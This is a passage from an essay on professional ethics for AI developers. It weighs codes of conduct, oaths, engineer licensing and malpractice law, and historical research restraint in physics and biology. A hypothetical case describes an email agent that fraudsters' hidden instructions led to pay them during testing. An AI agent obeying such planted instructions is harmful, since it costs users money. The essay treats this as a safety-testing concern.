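These principles imply fairly clearly that the company in the invented case should wait, whereas the ACM code and the proposed oaths give no clear answer. But the head of testing can only recommend waiting, and most of the principles are addressed to people who can decide. Saunders had the same difficulty at OpenAI. An early draft of its framework for dangerous capabilities did not rule out releasing models at the highest risk level, "Critical". Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such models unless it could first reduce the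 risk. The chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers on whether a model was safe enough, and many or all of the people who had objected later left. Their judgement changed the policy, but the company kept the power to decide how to apply it.

### How a rule becomes obvious

Saunders's principles take some effort to apply, and a norm for thousands of developers probably has to be simpler. In *Ethical Design Patterns*, Anna Salamon asks how people arrive at moral rules that everybody can use. She borrows the idea of a design pattern from programming, where it means a standard solution to a common problem, used to keep large programs understandable. She argues that rules such as "tell the truth" do something similar for people by making it easier to predict how others will behave.

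Salamon's best example is drunk driving. The American campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving spread phrases like "Friends don't let friends drive drunk", which made it easier to take a friend's keys without starting a fight. The "designated driver" dealt with the objection that everybody still had to get home. She calls such devices bridging heuristics because they let people respect two rules that would otherwise conflict.

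She thinks AI lacks such bridges. Many people find it obvious that companies shouldn't build something if most experts give it more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. Some of them hesitate to say so because they also believe government control of technology can lead to tyranny. A professional norm might work as a bridge, since developers could restrain one another without giving a government control. But people who fear extinction would have no reason to accept the norm unless it restrained developers effectively.

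A reader who commented on Salamon's essay doubted that anyone could design such a consensus in advance. People agreed about cigarettes, leaded petrol and drunk driving only after much visible damage. Salamon notes that the law also supported the drunk-driving norm, with penalties for drivers and sometimes for bartenders. AI developers who wanted a norm against catastrophic risks would have to establish it without accident statistics, and perhaps without legal penalties.

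Even a rule that every developer accepts is of little use in a company that can't act on it. Researchers use the term *high-reliability organisation* for organisations, such as nuclear aircraft carriers, that run very dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. Their staff study near misses closely, and in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem decides what to do, whatever their rank. Most organisations don't work like this, and most software companies have never needed to, because they can usually fix a bug after release.

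An AI company that intends to stop when a model looks dangerous would need many of the same habits. Somebody has to notice a subtle warning that threatens the year's main project. Managers then have to stop the work, even though this leaves dozens of researchers idle and any who disagree can take the same ideas to a less careful rival. Caution also fades with familiarity. Some people who handle dangerous pathogens begin to skip steps after months without an accident, despite strict training. Hospitals that set out to copy high-reliability organisations needed years to do it, so a company that starts building these habits only when it has a dangerous model will probably be too late.

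### Does reading the ACM code change decisions?

The ACM says its code should serve as a basis for ethical decision-making. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full one.

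All participants then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had described on an online forum. They could pick one of two actions or say they were unsure. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and cut the car's pollution only during them.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write the cheating software, and so did 21 of the 56 who hadn't. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the code nor stayed on the page for at least thirty seconds.

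The study does not show that codes do nothing. It was small and could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. For example, on a question about the duty to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code chose one of the answers, compared with 59% of those without it, a gap that could be chance. The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that. The participants were predicting their own behaviour, with no job at stake. Mittelstadt's meta-analysis found that codes had an effect where organisations enforced them, and nobody was going to enforce this one.

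McNamara and colleagues had one more positive result. When they asked whether any of the situations reminded participants of news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those students had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention the scandal. This suggests, as virtue ethicists would expect, that a remembered case can guide people where a general principle doesn't. But the researchers did not assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may have been more careful to begin with. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about experienced developers.

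### Experiments on oaths

The evidence for oaths is better. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths, proposed and selected by 44 researchers, on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The participants earned money by sorting things quickly, then reported their income and paid a 35% tax on it. They could under-report without penalty, though they knew the tax went to the Red Cross.

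Ten of the oaths raised the average share of income that people declared by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, 31.3% of people who took no oath cheated, compared with 18.5% of those who took the most effective one, a promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". The next most effective oath stated that misreporting was forbidden. Oaths that appealed to people's self-image, with words such as "I am an honest person", had no significant effect. Oaths also worked better when people took them just before reporting their income instead of before the sorting task.

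The proposed oaths for AI scientists look more like the ones that failed. A promise at graduation to use AI for the benefit of humanity is very general and comes years before the decisions that matter. The experts in Zickfeld's study could not predict which oaths would work best, so the good intentions of the people who write an oath are weak evidence that it will work.

A small study can miss a real effect. If the ACM code had improved decisions as much as the best oath reduced cheating, an experiment with about fifty professionals in each group would more likely than not have failed to detect it.

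Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of studies in which an oath reduced dishonesty only slightly, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. In one of the studies, the oath increased dishonesty. Earlier tests outside the laboratory had often found no effect.

Since 2015, the Netherlands has required everybody who works in finance to swear an oath to put customers' interests at the centre and to act with care, among other things. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to 201 bank branches. Each actor posed as a customer who wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and had €12,000 in savings. An independent Dutch institute recommended keeping about €3,800 in reserve, which left enough to pay for the car, so the honest advice was to use the savings. But a loan would earn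 the bank money.

A third of the actors' visits followed this script alone. In another third, the actor first said they had heard of the banker's oath and asked what it was for. In the rest, the actor asked how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath. Weitzel and Kirchler also asked members of the public and Dutch policy experts, many of them regulators, to predict the results.

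| Share of advisers who favoured the loan | Actual | Experts' predictions | Public's predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reminder | 46.3% | 63.1% | 45.0% |
| Question about customers' interests | 35.8% | 41.8% | 43.4% |
| Question about the oath | 29.9% | 36.9% | 38.4% |

Asking advisers about the oath reduced the share who favoured the loan by about 16 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. Asking about customers' interests had no significant effect, which Weitzel and Kirchler take as evidence that the oath did more than remind advisers of their customers. That inference is weak, because the two groups of 67 differed by only four advisers. Some advisers also seem to have become neutral instead of recommending savings, and the average strength of the advice hardly changed.

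The law required all the advisers to have taken the oath, so the study could measure the effect of a reminder but not of the oath itself. Nearly half of the advisers who got no reminder still favoured the loan. A customer who asks about the oath may also seem better informed, and earlier research found that advisers treat such customers better.

### Why an oath might not change an engineering decision

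An oath can give people another reason to do what they already believe is right. In the tax game, the players all knew what they had earned, so they knew what honesty required. The head of testing in the invented case may be honest and still not know whether the patched model is safe. She needs better evidence, which an oath to protect humanity won't provide.

An oath's effect also depends on who benefits from the wrong choice. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports an experiment in which a truth-telling oath cut lying from 56% to 41%. The oath more than halved selfish lies, which hurt the listener, but had much less effect on lies that benefited both people. A shortcut in engineering often looks more like the second kind. The team meets its deadline, customers get the product sooner, and any harm falls later on people the engineer will never meet.

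Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *Why do oaths work?*, distinguish three deterrents to breaking an oath: looking bad to the other person involved, to an audience and to oneself. These probably do little to deter an engineer who has sworn a vague oath. Someone who has promised to benefit humanity can release almost any model and sincerely believe they have kept the promise, and colleagues will find it hard to prove otherwise.

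A person playing the tax game also decides alone what to put on the form, whereas dozens of people contribute to a model, and a manager can usually find someone else to do what one of them refuses to do. Volkswagen's engineers did object to the cheating software, as McNamara and colleagues recount, but only to management and never to the authorities. At least some of them already knew it was wrong, so a better oath would have had to make them go outside the company, at considerable risk to their careers.

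A narrower promise might do more. On the day of a release decision, each tester could sign a statement that the report includes every test in which the model broke into a network. Like the most effective oath in Zickfeld's experiment, this statement would be specific and come just before the temptation to lie, and it would be easy to check later. Executives could still release the model, but it would be harder for them to claim that nobody had told them about the break-ins.

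### Who should carry the responsibility?

Training individuals appeals to companies because it is cheap and leaves the business as it was. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the engineer who broke the oath. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) describes a similar response in the Netherlands, after a study found that two thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it. The minister said that people who failed to keep it could face disciplinary proceedings and look for another job. But the bank advisers in Weitzel and Kirchler's study had sales targets to meet and promotions to think about, even though Dutch law had banned commissions. Some of the responsibility surely belonged to whoever set those targets.

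Siafakas concedes much of this. He writes that personal responsibility alone cannot prevent the misuse of AI. The oath is a small part of his plan, which also includes ethics committees, regulators with influence over funding, and eventually a treaty that a world court would enforce.

Virtue ethicists can reply that the objection misunderstands how people acquire good habits. Aristotle thought that citizens became just by living under good laws, and a developer's character likewise depends on what the company rewards. On this view, a company that wants honest testers has to stop punishing them for reporting bad news. Hagendorff discusses both what individuals should do and how organisations can cultivate the virtues he lists. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason why changing the organisation is not enough. Institutions need money and status to survive, and he argues that pursuing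 them will corrupt the work unless some of the people doing it are brave and truthful enough to resist.

This is a good answer to the charge that virtue ethics ignores companies, but it gives less assurance about what companies will do, since an ethics course costs far less than giving testers the power to delay a product. Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier study of a Dutch bank that gave its advisers ethics training and then sent in people posing as customers to see what advice they gave. The training had no detectable effect.

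## Licensing and disciplining AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, has proposed a plan under which engineers who ignored their profession's standards could lose the right to build commercial AI, whereas those who ignore an ethics course usually keep their jobs. She thinks lawmakers focus too much on companies and finished products, after engineers have already made the decisions that matter. Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic, some of which reached hospitals within four weeks. Reviewers examined 62 tools for reading chest scans and found none fit for clinical use.

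### How the plan would work

Lawmakers would first have to create a licensing board. American states license most professions, but Sharma prefers one federal board because AI products cross borders easily. The board would include engineers and members of the public, and practising engineers would not have a majority.

The board would then define who counts as an AI engineer. Sharma would license people who build commercial products and exempt academic researchers and open-source contributors, whom she compares to doctors doing laboratory research, which is not practising medicine. Training a model would require a licence, but compiling the data or testing the model might not. She leaves such cases to the board because the answers will change, as they have in medicine, where nurse practitioners now do work that the law once reserved for doctors.

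The exemption is a serious gap. An experimental drug normally stays in the laboratory until somebody approves it, but anyone can download an open-weight model as soon as its developers publish it. A frontier company could also describe much of its riskiest work as research, since it may train and use a model for months before selling it.

Applicants would have to show they were competent. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, leaves the board to decide whether that means a particular degree, an exam or some years of work. She would also change AI degrees, because very few require a course in safety, security or ethics.

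Licensed engineers would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma would model these standards on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on that manual, reviewing research, testing draft criteria on patients and answering public comments. She calls the existing standards for AI threadbare by comparison. She is right, but AI changes a great deal in six years. Six years before her article appeared, OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2, which often failed to keep a story coherent for a page.

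Finally, tribunals would enforce the standards. A colleague or a member of the public could complain about an engineer, and the board would investigate and hold a hearing if the complaint looked serious. Its penalties would range from extra training and fines to suspending or revoking the licence, and the engineer could appeal.

AI companies build models in large teams, so a tribunal might struggle to identify who is responsible for a fault. Sharma proposes a rule based on the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that whoever was in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held the engineer who put his seal on the final design responsible for all of it. Sharma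 would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product, making that person responsible for everything from the choice of data to the last safety test. This partly answers Mittelstadt's complaint that nobody can trace an AI system's faults to one person, because one person would have agreed in advance to take responsibility for them.

### The power to refuse

Sharma expects the licence to have an effect before anyone complains, because she thinks an AI engineer could refuse an unsafe deadline as a doctor can refuse an unsafe workload. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients in a day if that would mean treating them negligently. The doctor can cite professional standards, and the hospital has its own reason to listen because it usually pays for the doctor's malpractice insurance. In an October 2026 interview with Gosier, Sharma said that licensed engineers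 could "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign".

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in AI development*, explain why engineers seldom refuse now. Their example is a team that discovers its hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the tool would make it perform worse, and when the developers complain, management threatens to replace them. They based this on conversations with developers who approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs. These conversations are good evidence that the problem exists, but little evidence of how common it is.

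A mandatory licence would make it harder to threaten developers with replacement, because any replacement would have to follow the same code. Strümke and colleagues think it would also solve the companies' version of the dilemma, because no company could gain an advantage from unethical work if nobody would do it. Managers and society would still have to decide how much performance to give up for fairness, but they could no longer leave the developer to bear the consequences.

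The argument depends on nearly every engineer refusing. Suppose a manager can ask twenty engineers to approve a launch, and each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If each has a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees falls to about 18%. Vague standards will therefore do little to stop a launch, even in a conscientious profession, because the manager needs only one engineer who interprets them loosely enough to approve.

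### Is there a standard of care for AI?

A licence also affects how courts judge negligence. In an ordinary case, a jury decides what a reasonably careful person would have done, and it may decide that a whole industry has been careless. For doctors and lawyers, courts apply a *customary care* standard, under which the jury decides only whether the defendant departed from practices the profession accepts. Experts must testify about what those practices are, and a doctor who followed a respectable minority view has not been negligent.

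Sharma presents customary care as a benefit for engineers. AI systems sometimes fail however carefully people build them, and a jury that sees an injured plaintiff may assume that someone was at fault. Under customary care, engineers who had followed the profession's standards would be fairly safe from liability.

In *AI Malpractice*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) doubts that AI developers should get this treatment yet. He thinks it suits occupations that must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, that sometimes cause serious harm even when the work is done well, and that society cannot do without. He thinks ordinary software developers meet all three conditions. AI developers certainly cause unavoidable harm, in his view, but he finds the case for the other two conditions weaker.

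Much of AI developers' work involved less judgement than outsiders suppose. Developers typically took existing software, adjusted a few settings and let training determine the rest. They chose the settings by trial and error, so experts could not explain what made a choice careful or careless. Testing was also immature, since developers mostly used historical data and models often did worse in real use. Still, Choi thought AI was easier to measure than ordinary software, so experts might eventually agree on standards that a jury could apply without deferring to custom.

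Choi also doubted that society depended on AI. Courts faced a similar question about early aviation, which was promising, dangerous and not yet essential. They made aircraft operators pay for the harm they caused, however careful they had been, and Choi favoured the same *strict liability* for AI until it became essential. That part of his argument has weakened, because people and businesses rely on AI much more now than when he wrote. He also questioned whether an occupation should govern itself when many of its most prominent members say that it can't, and that doubt has not weakened.

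Later the same year, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) was a little more favourable to customary care. Choi saw reasons to expect agreement, since there were not many commercial developers and they used similar methods. But experts did not agree on reliable ways to measure the risks of AI, according to the US government's voluntary framework for managing them. Choi suggested starting with a list of the worst practices, as cybersecurity organisations have done.

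Sharma thinks the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession, because fields develop standards through professions. She and Choi also disagree about whether licensing is necessary. Sharma expects courts to refuse to apply the customary care standard to an unlicensed occupation. Choi replies that judges first applied it to doctors when medical education was poor and the profession had little prestige. He may be right about the history, but he acknowledges that a recent and influential restatement of American tort law treats education and licensing as marks of a profession, which makes Sharma's prediction safer.

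A serious drawback of the customary-care standard for frontier AI is that a jury could not fault a company for testing its models hastily if every other company did the same. Under ordinary negligence, the jury could find that the whole industry should have done better. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that developers may face far greater liability under ordinary negligence. The customary standard would therefore help the public only if the licensing board had already made careful practice the custom.

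### An order to ship early

Suppose an engineer leads the team behind an AI agent that answers email for small businesses and can pay their bills. The team plans to test the agent on 400 emails in which fraudsters have hidden instructions. It has tested 250 so far and fixed the three cases in which the agent paid the fraudster. Testing the other 150, which involve longer conversations, would take two more weeks. On Thursday the head of product tells the engineer to launch on Monday because a large customer is about to choose a rival. At the same failure rate, the agent would pay the fraudster in about two of the untested cases, and probably more than two because they are harder.

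Without a licence, the engineer can object in writing, but the head of product can overrule her or give the launch to somebody else. In most American states the company could also fire her for refusing, unless whistleblower law protected her. She can warn of a lawsuit, since AI developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care to people they foreseeably put at risk, according to an article in Lawfare. But that duty mainly covers physical injury and property damage. The agent's victims would lose only money, and Choi notes that courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely economic losses. The head of product may reasonably decide that the warning does not justify delaying the launch by two weeks.

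Now suppose she needs a licence, and the profession forbids anyone to release an agent that handles money until a licensed engineer has signed to confirm that it has completed a standard set of tests. She can tell the head of product that signing before the tests are finished could end her career, and that any colleague who signed instead would run the same risk. The warning about a lawsuit is also stronger, because the rule against claims for economic loss does not apply to professional malpractice. The company's insurer would presumably want the tests finished too. The launch probably slips by two weeks, and if a fraudster later finds a trick that none of the 400 emails contained, she has a good defence.

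The result would be different if the standard required only "adequate" testing. Some licensed engineer would sincerely believe that 250 emails were adequate, and customary care protects sincere minority opinions. If the profession let each company write its own test plan, the company could also write a shorter one next time. Most of the engineer's power in this example comes from the rule's specific requirements, which somebody would have to agree on and keep up to date.

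### How well medical boards discipline doctors

Medical boards have had a century to discipline doctors, and their record is discouraging. Sharma concedes that the boards are short of staff and money, and quotes the complaint that professional discipline is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated".

Sharma argues that medical boards cannot afford to monitor how doctors practise, so they tolerate poor care. They do sometimes act, and she points out that several doctors lost their licences during the pandemic for spreading misinformation about the vaccine. But those doctors had presumably spread it publicly, and careless treatment is much harder for a board to detect.

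A board that cannot watch doctors at work has to rely on complaints, and other doctors are often best placed to make them. Choi accepts that this reliance on colleagues is a weakness of any self-governing profession, because a "conspiracy of silence" among members could protect bad practitioners.

AI engineers would have their own reasons not to speak up. When dozens of people work on the same model, each can easily assume that somebody else has raised a concern. An engineer who reports a colleague will often also be reporting the employer's main project, which makes retaliation more likely. Users of a chatbot have no way of knowing that its developers skipped a test, whereas a doctor's mistakes sometimes come to light because a patient is injured.

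To address this, Sharma proposes that the government fund the board generously, open its proceedings to the public, and appoint lay members who have an interest in strict enforcement. Sharma also suggests handing enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards. These changes would probably help, but they would turn professional self-regulation into something close to a central authority. A federal board would decide who may build commercial AI, and a federal agency would punish those who broke the rules. Engineers would still write the standards, unlike in ordinary regulation, but this difference is smaller than the comparison with an oath suggests.

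### The exam that 81 people took

The United States has already tried to license software engineers. Texas was the first state to do so, in 1998, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers, or NSPE (2018). Candidates there had to take an exam in another branch of engineering until NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE organisations helped develop one for software. Ten state licensing boards supported the new exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and candidates first took it in 2013.

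NCEES, the national council that runs US engineering exams, announced in 2018 that only 81 people had taken its software engineering licensing exam in five sittings. Its rules require a review when fewer than 50 people take an exam for the first time in two consecutive sittings. The review committee saw little prospect of more candidates, and NCEES held the exam for the last time in April 2019.

One obstacle was the general engineering exam that candidates first had to pass. It covered subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which a programmer may never use. Aaron Collins, an engineering dean who supports licensing, acknowledges that many competent software engineers lack the background for the exam.

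But few software engineers had any reason to try. Most American states require engineers who sell their services directly to the public to have a licence, but exempt those who work for a company. NSPE counts such exemptions in 53 states and territories and wants to abolish them. Its *Licensure Exemptions* argues that exempt engineers escape the legal and ethical duties of licensed ones. An article in Machine Design suggests that licensed engineers in charge at Boeing could well have prevented the 737 MAX disasters. Nobody can test that claim, but the exemptions clearly affect who gets a licence. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had one, because state agencies require a licensed engineer to approve many civil engineering designs. The figure for electrical engineers was 10%.

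Sharma's licence would be mandatory for commercial work, so it would not fail for lack of candidates. It could still run into problems described in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, which explains why an ACM task force unanimously decided in 2001 against licensing the people who write safety-critical software. Examiners usually took three years to update an exam, by which time much of the material would be out of date. Because candidates had gone to court over subjective marking, examiners used only multiple-choice questions, which test judgement poorly. Experts had not agreed on what people needed to know to write safety-critical software. An exam that set a minimum standard would also exclude too few people to make software much safer.

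The task force also worried that malpractice law would gradually let lawyers, jurors and insurers decide what counted as good engineering, and that an engineer might have to choose between the safest design and the one that was easiest to defend in court. The customary-care standard is supposed to prevent this by making juries defer to the profession, but it can't do so where the profession has no settled custom.

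### Objections to licensing

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he saw the appeal of Sharma's plan but that it had never seemed feasible. Many of his readers thought it would also do harm, and several said that professions use licences to keep newcomers out and raise their own pay. Sharma accepts that some do. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she replies that even severe critics of licensing accept it where customers cannot judge the quality of a service, which is true of AI. The lay members of her proposed board would resist unnecessary barriers, and antitrust law limits what a licensing board may do for its members' benefit. Her answer is reasonable as long as the board's practising engineers don't all come from the companies that would gain most from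 keeping rivals out.

Another reader objected that licensing works only in fields that change slowly. Sharma thinks engineers would update their standards faster than legislators could, and that the first standards need only forbid the worst practices. Security researchers support her claim about speed, since Project Zero and Anthropic both rewrote their disclosure deadlines within a few days in November 2026. But each could act alone, and a board that consulted the public and gave accused engineers a fair hearing would take much longer. Sharma told Gosier that professionalisation was "not a quick fix".

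A few companies employ most of the people who build frontier models, so an engineer who refuses an order may have few other places to work. Sharma argues that a licence would help because it belongs to the engineer, who could leave and use it to reassure investors in a new company. That may work for someone building a hiring tool, but it won't help much at the frontier, where training a single system could cost $500 million, according to a forecast Sharma cites. Concentration would help her plan in another way, because a board would have fewer workplaces to watch. Choi adds that a small community can more easily agree on good practice.

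She has no real answer about developers abroad. She told Gosier that the United States will not slow down unless its competitors do, that Chinese companies are producing comparably powerful models, and that only a multilateral agreement would change this. A country could require a licensed engineer to approve every AI product sold there, wherever its developers worked. Foreign companies that wanted customers there would have a reason to comply, but the rule would not stop people from downloading a model from another country and running it themselves.

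The last objection is that AI engineers have no equivalent of a doctor's patient. One of Schneier's readers said the Hippocratic oath was never meant for corporate employees, and Mittelstadt had made a similar point about the lack of a shared aim. Sharma answers that professionals often owe duties to people who never hired them. A city commissions a bridge, but its residents suffer if it collapses, and courts have held accountants liable to some outsiders who relied on their work. AI engineers can therefore have a duty to the public without having a client, but it is harder to say what that duty requires. Everybody who uses a bridge wants it to stay up, whereas the people affected by a lending model want different things from it. The duty would be clearest for dangers that threaten nearly everyone, such as an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

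Negligence law requires an injury, so a court cannot act on those dangers until they have caused one. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light but hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but has not been negligent in law. The same is true of an engineer who releases an untested model that happens to injure no one. A licensing board could suspend that engineer before anyone was hurt, if a colleague was willing to report the release.

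## Scientists who agree to hold back research

Researchers have sometimes responded to a danger before it harmed anyone by agreeing among themselves to keep results secret or not to do certain experiments. Physicists kept their uranium research secret in 1940. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974 and later tried to prevent others altogether. Keeping research secret is a much weaker restraint than stopping it. The physicists continued their research and only hid it from other countries, so they did nothing to prevent the United States from building a bomb.

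### Uranium in 1939 and 1940

The physicist Leo Szilárd began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on letters and interviews, British physicists thought Szilárd's reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and found scientific secrecy alien.

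In January 1939 news reached New York that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei and set off an explosion. Leo Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of an explosion, which he considered unlikely, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

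Szilárd also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot on another matter and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had just found the same thing. As the group finished its papers, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay them.

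At the end of March, Szilárd and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals wait to print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep such important results from military experts. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper before it appeared.

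Joliot refused. His team thought a bomb was many years away and wanted to develop nuclear power, but funding might be hard to get if somebody else published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. They had also read a news release that wrongly credited an American team with their discovery. The Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published too. In April the French estimated in print that each fission released three or four neutrons, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

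*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, lists Fermi among the physicists behind the early attempts at restriction, but Weart's evidence shows that he resisted secrecy at almost every stage. In 1940, Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to withhold it. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, though the German project had other problems.

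The American government still would not impose secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers that might be sensitive. His colleagues read them and advised whether to print them. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks he had stopped American publication of sensitive fission research. Smyth calls the scheme purely voluntary and reports that it was still nominally in effect in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and hardly any papers came in for review.

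Nobody could have punished physicists for refusing to hold back research, either when Szilárd asked them in 1939 or when Breit did in 1940. But by June 1940 German troops were defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed Breit's plan six months earlier. Unlike Szilárd, Breit had an official position, and he needed only American agreement because war had already silenced physicists in Britain, France and Germany. The consensus did not outlast the war. According to Physics Today, former Manhattan Project scientists soon campaigned against nuclear secrecy, arguing that there was "no secret to be kept".

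### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of work: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

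The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, and the signatories included some of the scientists most likely to do them first, so a researcher who waited was in little danger of being beaten by one of them. The signatories also promised a conference, so nobody had to give up the work indefinitely.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Many wanted to resume work quickly. Lawyers warned that a laboratory could face lawsuits if an employee fell ill, which seems to have made some attendees more cautious. The conference replaced the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Researchers could do low-risk experiments in an ordinary laboratory, riskier ones required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and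 the most dangerous ones were still postponed.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders, which allowed it to punish people who broke them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost research grants and the chairmanship of his department. Private companies did not have to follow the rules, but most said they would. NIH relaxed the rules within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened.

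Critics complain that the organisers left deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, and that scientists wrote the rules partly to avoid stricter ones from Congress. Both complaints are fair, but the pause itself is good evidence that scientists will keep a short, specific promise that does little more than delay their work.

### He Jiankui's breach

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much cheaper to alter an embryo's DNA, including changes that the resulting child could pass on. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, publicly discouraged anyone from trying this in patients. That December an international summit organised by American, British and Chinese scientific academies said such attempts would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly approved. The organisers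 did not say who would decide when society approved, and they allowed research on embryos that would not be implanted.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Chinese investigators said he had raised the money himself and evaded supervision. Several American scientists had known something about his plans. Some urged him to stop, but none of them made the plans public, and there was no international body to report them to.

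Reich described how colleagues ostracised He Jiankui afterwards, so the profession took the norm seriously. But a journal can reject a paper only after the researcher has done the work, and in this case two children had already been born. He Jiankui's three-year prison sentence was for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

One scientist broke a norm that thousands of others kept, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes. Funders had little influence over him because he could raise his own money. That gap in funders' influence has since grown, and by 2025 American start-ups were attracting private investment for embryo-editing research.

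### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. It might grow normally, but the immune systems, viruses and antibiotics that stop ordinary bacteria might not work against it. In December 2024, 38 prominent researchers warned that such bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024).

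Scientists had published a similar warning in 1992, but funders still paid for work on mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million in 2019 to a team that hoped to build them, and that Chinese and European funders supported related projects. The 2024 warning had more effect, probably because some of its authors had worked on mirror life themselves and then decided against it. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports that one of them, Kate Adamala, said virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to.

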